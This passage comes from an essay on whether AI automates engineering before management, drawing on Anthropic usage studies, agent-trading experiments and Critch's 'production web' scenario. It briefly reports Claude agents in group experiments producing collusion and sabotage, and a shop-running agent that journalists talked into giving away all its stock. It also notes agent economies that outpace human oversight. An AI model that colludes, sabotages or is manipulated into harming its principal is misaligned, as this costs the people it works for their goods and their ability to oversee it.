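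For managers, the evidence is thinner. Block and other companies that cut managers and cited AI have not shown that software now does the managers' work. In the *Working with AI* interviews, some managers used AI-written reports on workloads and error rates to question staff about falling efficiency almost as it happened. That gives them more control over their staff, at least if the reports are accurate. But a chief investment officer in the same interviews found that an AI-generated financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions.

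### Whether rivals have to follow

Competitive pressure to produce is easiest to see at AI companies. One Anthropic employee described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. One of Anthropic's startup customers said it would need four times as many employees without AI. A rival that did the same work without it would have trouble matching the startup's prices.

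Elsewhere the pressure still looks weak. Nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. If AI hasn't made the companies that use it more productive, their rivals can't have lost much business because of it. The executives expected an average productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years, which would put few competitors out of business. But the survey came out in February 2026, and the models have improved a great deal since then.

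AI adoption is rising, especially among larger firms. Census data charted by Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* show that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in some business function by October 2026. Firms that use AI more widely also tend to do better commercially. Competitive pressure could explain either fact, but firms might instead adopt AI because it has become more useful, and successful firms have more money to spend on it.

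None of these surveys separates pressure to automate engineering from pressure to automate management. This test favors engineering only in the software industry, where faster coding directly affects what a company can sell.

### Why coding came first

Companies can test code automatically. For example, a test can show within seconds whether a program sorts invoices in the right order. AI developers can run similar tests millions of times while training a model. According to the website OwnYourAI's summary of interviews with 53 of Anthropic's engineers and researchers, the interviewees often gave Claude tasks that were easy to verify, low-stakes or boring. A decision to enter a new market is none of these. Because its results may take years to appear, Catalini and colleagues' model treats such decisions as very expensive to verify.

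This advantage still exists, but it limits the use of coding agents less than it did. Between October 2025 and April 2026, writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of Claude Code sessions. No automated test can establish that a market analysis is sound, so users have evidently become willing to give agents work they have to judge themselves.

Training data also favored coding. Programmers have published huge amounts of code, often with a record of each change and the bug it fixed. Managers rarely publish the reasons for a decision, and nobody can observe what would have happened if they had decided differently. When Anthropic asked Claude users what AI would never be able to do, the most common answers were about judgment and knowledge of the particular situation. People with at least 15 years of experience were especially likely to mention building trust and managing others.

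The shortage of data is easing inside companies that reorganize around AI. At Anthropic, agents monitor employees' email and calendars and brief them before meetings. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff have come to regard work in unrecorded meetings and private messages as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged". Critch's management assistant needed the kind of record that these companies are now creating. Engineers who write everything down so that their agents can help them may be supplying the data for software that could later manage them. But a record of a company's decisions doesn't show which ones were good.

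Engineers can often undo mistakes in code easily by restoring an earlier version, but commercial mistakes can be permanent, since a company is unlikely to recover goods it has given away. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom talked an AI agent that ran a small shop into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

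But coding agents also now do more work that is hard to undo. The share of Claude Code sessions spent operating software, for example by deploying it or running live systems, grew from 14% to 21% in the same seven months. An error in this work can reach customers before anyone restores the old version.

The law helps to explain why boards are still human, but not why AI has made less progress with middle management than with programming. Delaware and Britain require human directors. But in most places anyone may write software, and no general rule prevents a company from letting AI set a budget or assign projects. The law isn't loosening, and Europe's new rules on platform work will reserve more decisions for people.

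A simpler reason is that programmers built the tools and were the first to use them. They knew what they wanted from a coding agent and could tell when it failed. This is changing as newer customers use Claude for a wider range of work.

Users don't expect management to catch up with programming soon. In Anthropic's survey, people in jobs where AI already does a lot expected about the same further progress over the next year as people in jobs where it does little. If they are right, programming will keep its lead even as AI improves at everything.

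### Managers who use coding agents

Some movement between engineering and management goes in the opposite direction from Critch's story. In the Claude Code study, managers are using AI to do engineering. Management, sales and legal occupations were the fastest-growing groups of users outside software.

People outside software occupations succeed at coding with Claude about as often as software professionals do. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if an AI model judged that the user had achieved the goal and the record contained firm evidence, such as a passed test. Among sessions that produced code, the rate was 29% for them and 34% for software professionals. Managers did slightly better than the software professionals. They may be good at giving clear instructions, but they may also be more likely to tell Claude that it succeeded, which counts as evidence.

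In the *Working with AI* interviews, a former airport operations manager built software to track vehicles. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had never programmed, built a program to monitor filtration rates and learned from Claude that it was written in Python. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruiting dashboard the same way, but gave up after working out the cost. The people who commissioned these programs generally can't maintain them, so someone else has to.

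Current AI adoption fits the early part of the engineering-first route well. A manager who can get working software without asking an engineer has less reason to hire one, and the company ends up with more systems that nobody on staff can inspect. But the manager still decides what to build, whereas in Critch's story that decision passes to a manager-assistant.

Claude already makes about 30% of the planning decisions in a typical session, but these are mostly about how to approach a task that a person has chosen. A manager-assistant would have to handle company strategy, which is a much larger matter. It would also have to supply the expertise that users now bring. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users with intermediate or greater expertise.

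### Engineers who supervise agents

Engineers are meanwhile becoming more like managers. By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. The share of employees' Claude sessions devoted to "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to keep track of them, rose from 10% to 22%. Even technical staff who manage no one spent 16% more time in meetings than the year before. Wilmers and colleagues also found that hiring managers emphasized autonomy and judgment more than before, and technical expertise less.

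For now, AI is creating management work for people. This resembles the "basic AI" case in Ide and Talamàs's model, where the most knowledgeable workers move into management. The decline in junior hiring also fits this case, although in the model nobody loses the chance to become knowledgeable.

The arrangement also creates a strong reason to automate the next step. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Without that wait, those sessions would take a fifth as long. The company would not become five times as fast, since people run several sessions at once and go home at night, but a manager looking for the main source of delay would find that it was human decisions. Critch expects a company on the engineering-first route to develop a manager-assistant at this point.

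Parts of an AI manager already exist. Claude Code's Plan Mode lets users approve a whole plan at the start instead of each action. Anthropic introduced it partly because people had begun to ignore repeated requests for approval. Agents also divide up projects and assign the pieces to other agents. In Critch's story, the software manages people first, but in practice AI may learn to manage other AI systems first, and a company might not think of that as automating management.

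### Agents that buy and sell

Software that makes deals could lead a company from automated engineering to automated management, and some commercial work is moving in this direction. Between November 2025 and February 2026, automated sales work and automated financial-market work each at least doubled their share of Claude's API use. The sales work includes researching potential customers and drafting emails to them. The financial work includes monitoring positions and proposing investments, though someone else may decide whether to make those investments.

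In *Project Deal*, Anthropic tested how well agents can trade with one another. Claude interviewed employees about what they wanted to sell, the prices they hoped for and how they liked to negotiate. Their agents then listed the items, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system, and the employees met in person to hand over the goods.

A more controlled experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), followed in September. Employees at six offices each gave away a book and sent an agent to find them a better one. After a five-minute conversation, an agent correctly guessed which of two books its owner would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The agents traded well but often had too little information about their owners' tastes. A company's purchasing agent would probably do better, because a specification for steel beams is much clearer than a person's taste in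 novels.

When Anthropic reran the trading with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. If that holds in real markets, a company couldn't make up for an older model by giving its agent better instructions. It would have to upgrade, even if its managers hadn't yet learned how the current version behaves.

These agents differ from Critch's negotiation software in that nobody had to build them with a coding assistant, because the same model can write code and negotiate. The order in which companies automate their work may therefore depend less on what AI can do than on where managers are willing to use it. Using one model for both also makes it easier for a company to move from automating one kind of work to automating the other, which blurs the difference between the routes.

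### Firms that trade without people

The engineering-first route also requires companies that deal with one another without human involvement, and there is little sign of them. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) see an economy emerging in which agents transact faster and on a larger scale than people can directly oversee. They classify such economies by whether people planned them and how closely they connect to the human economy, and they think current trends lead to a large, unplanned and closely connected one. A production web would start out this way and then need people less and less.

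Today's agents would struggle to run a production web. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one gives another a well-defined task and gets a result back. They do much worse as long-lived equals with different goals and nobody in charge, which is roughly the relationship between a steelmaker and a builder. Experiments with groups of Claude agents produced collusion, sabotage and coordination failures. Anthropic still expects some institutions to become "agent-only" where agents are faster or cheaper than people.

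A production web needs factories as well as software, but American manufacturers, retailers and wholesalers have adopted AI more slowly than software, finance and professional firms. An automated software company can improve its own tools, and perhaps negotiate its own contracts, but it still buys its electricity and computers from companies that people run.
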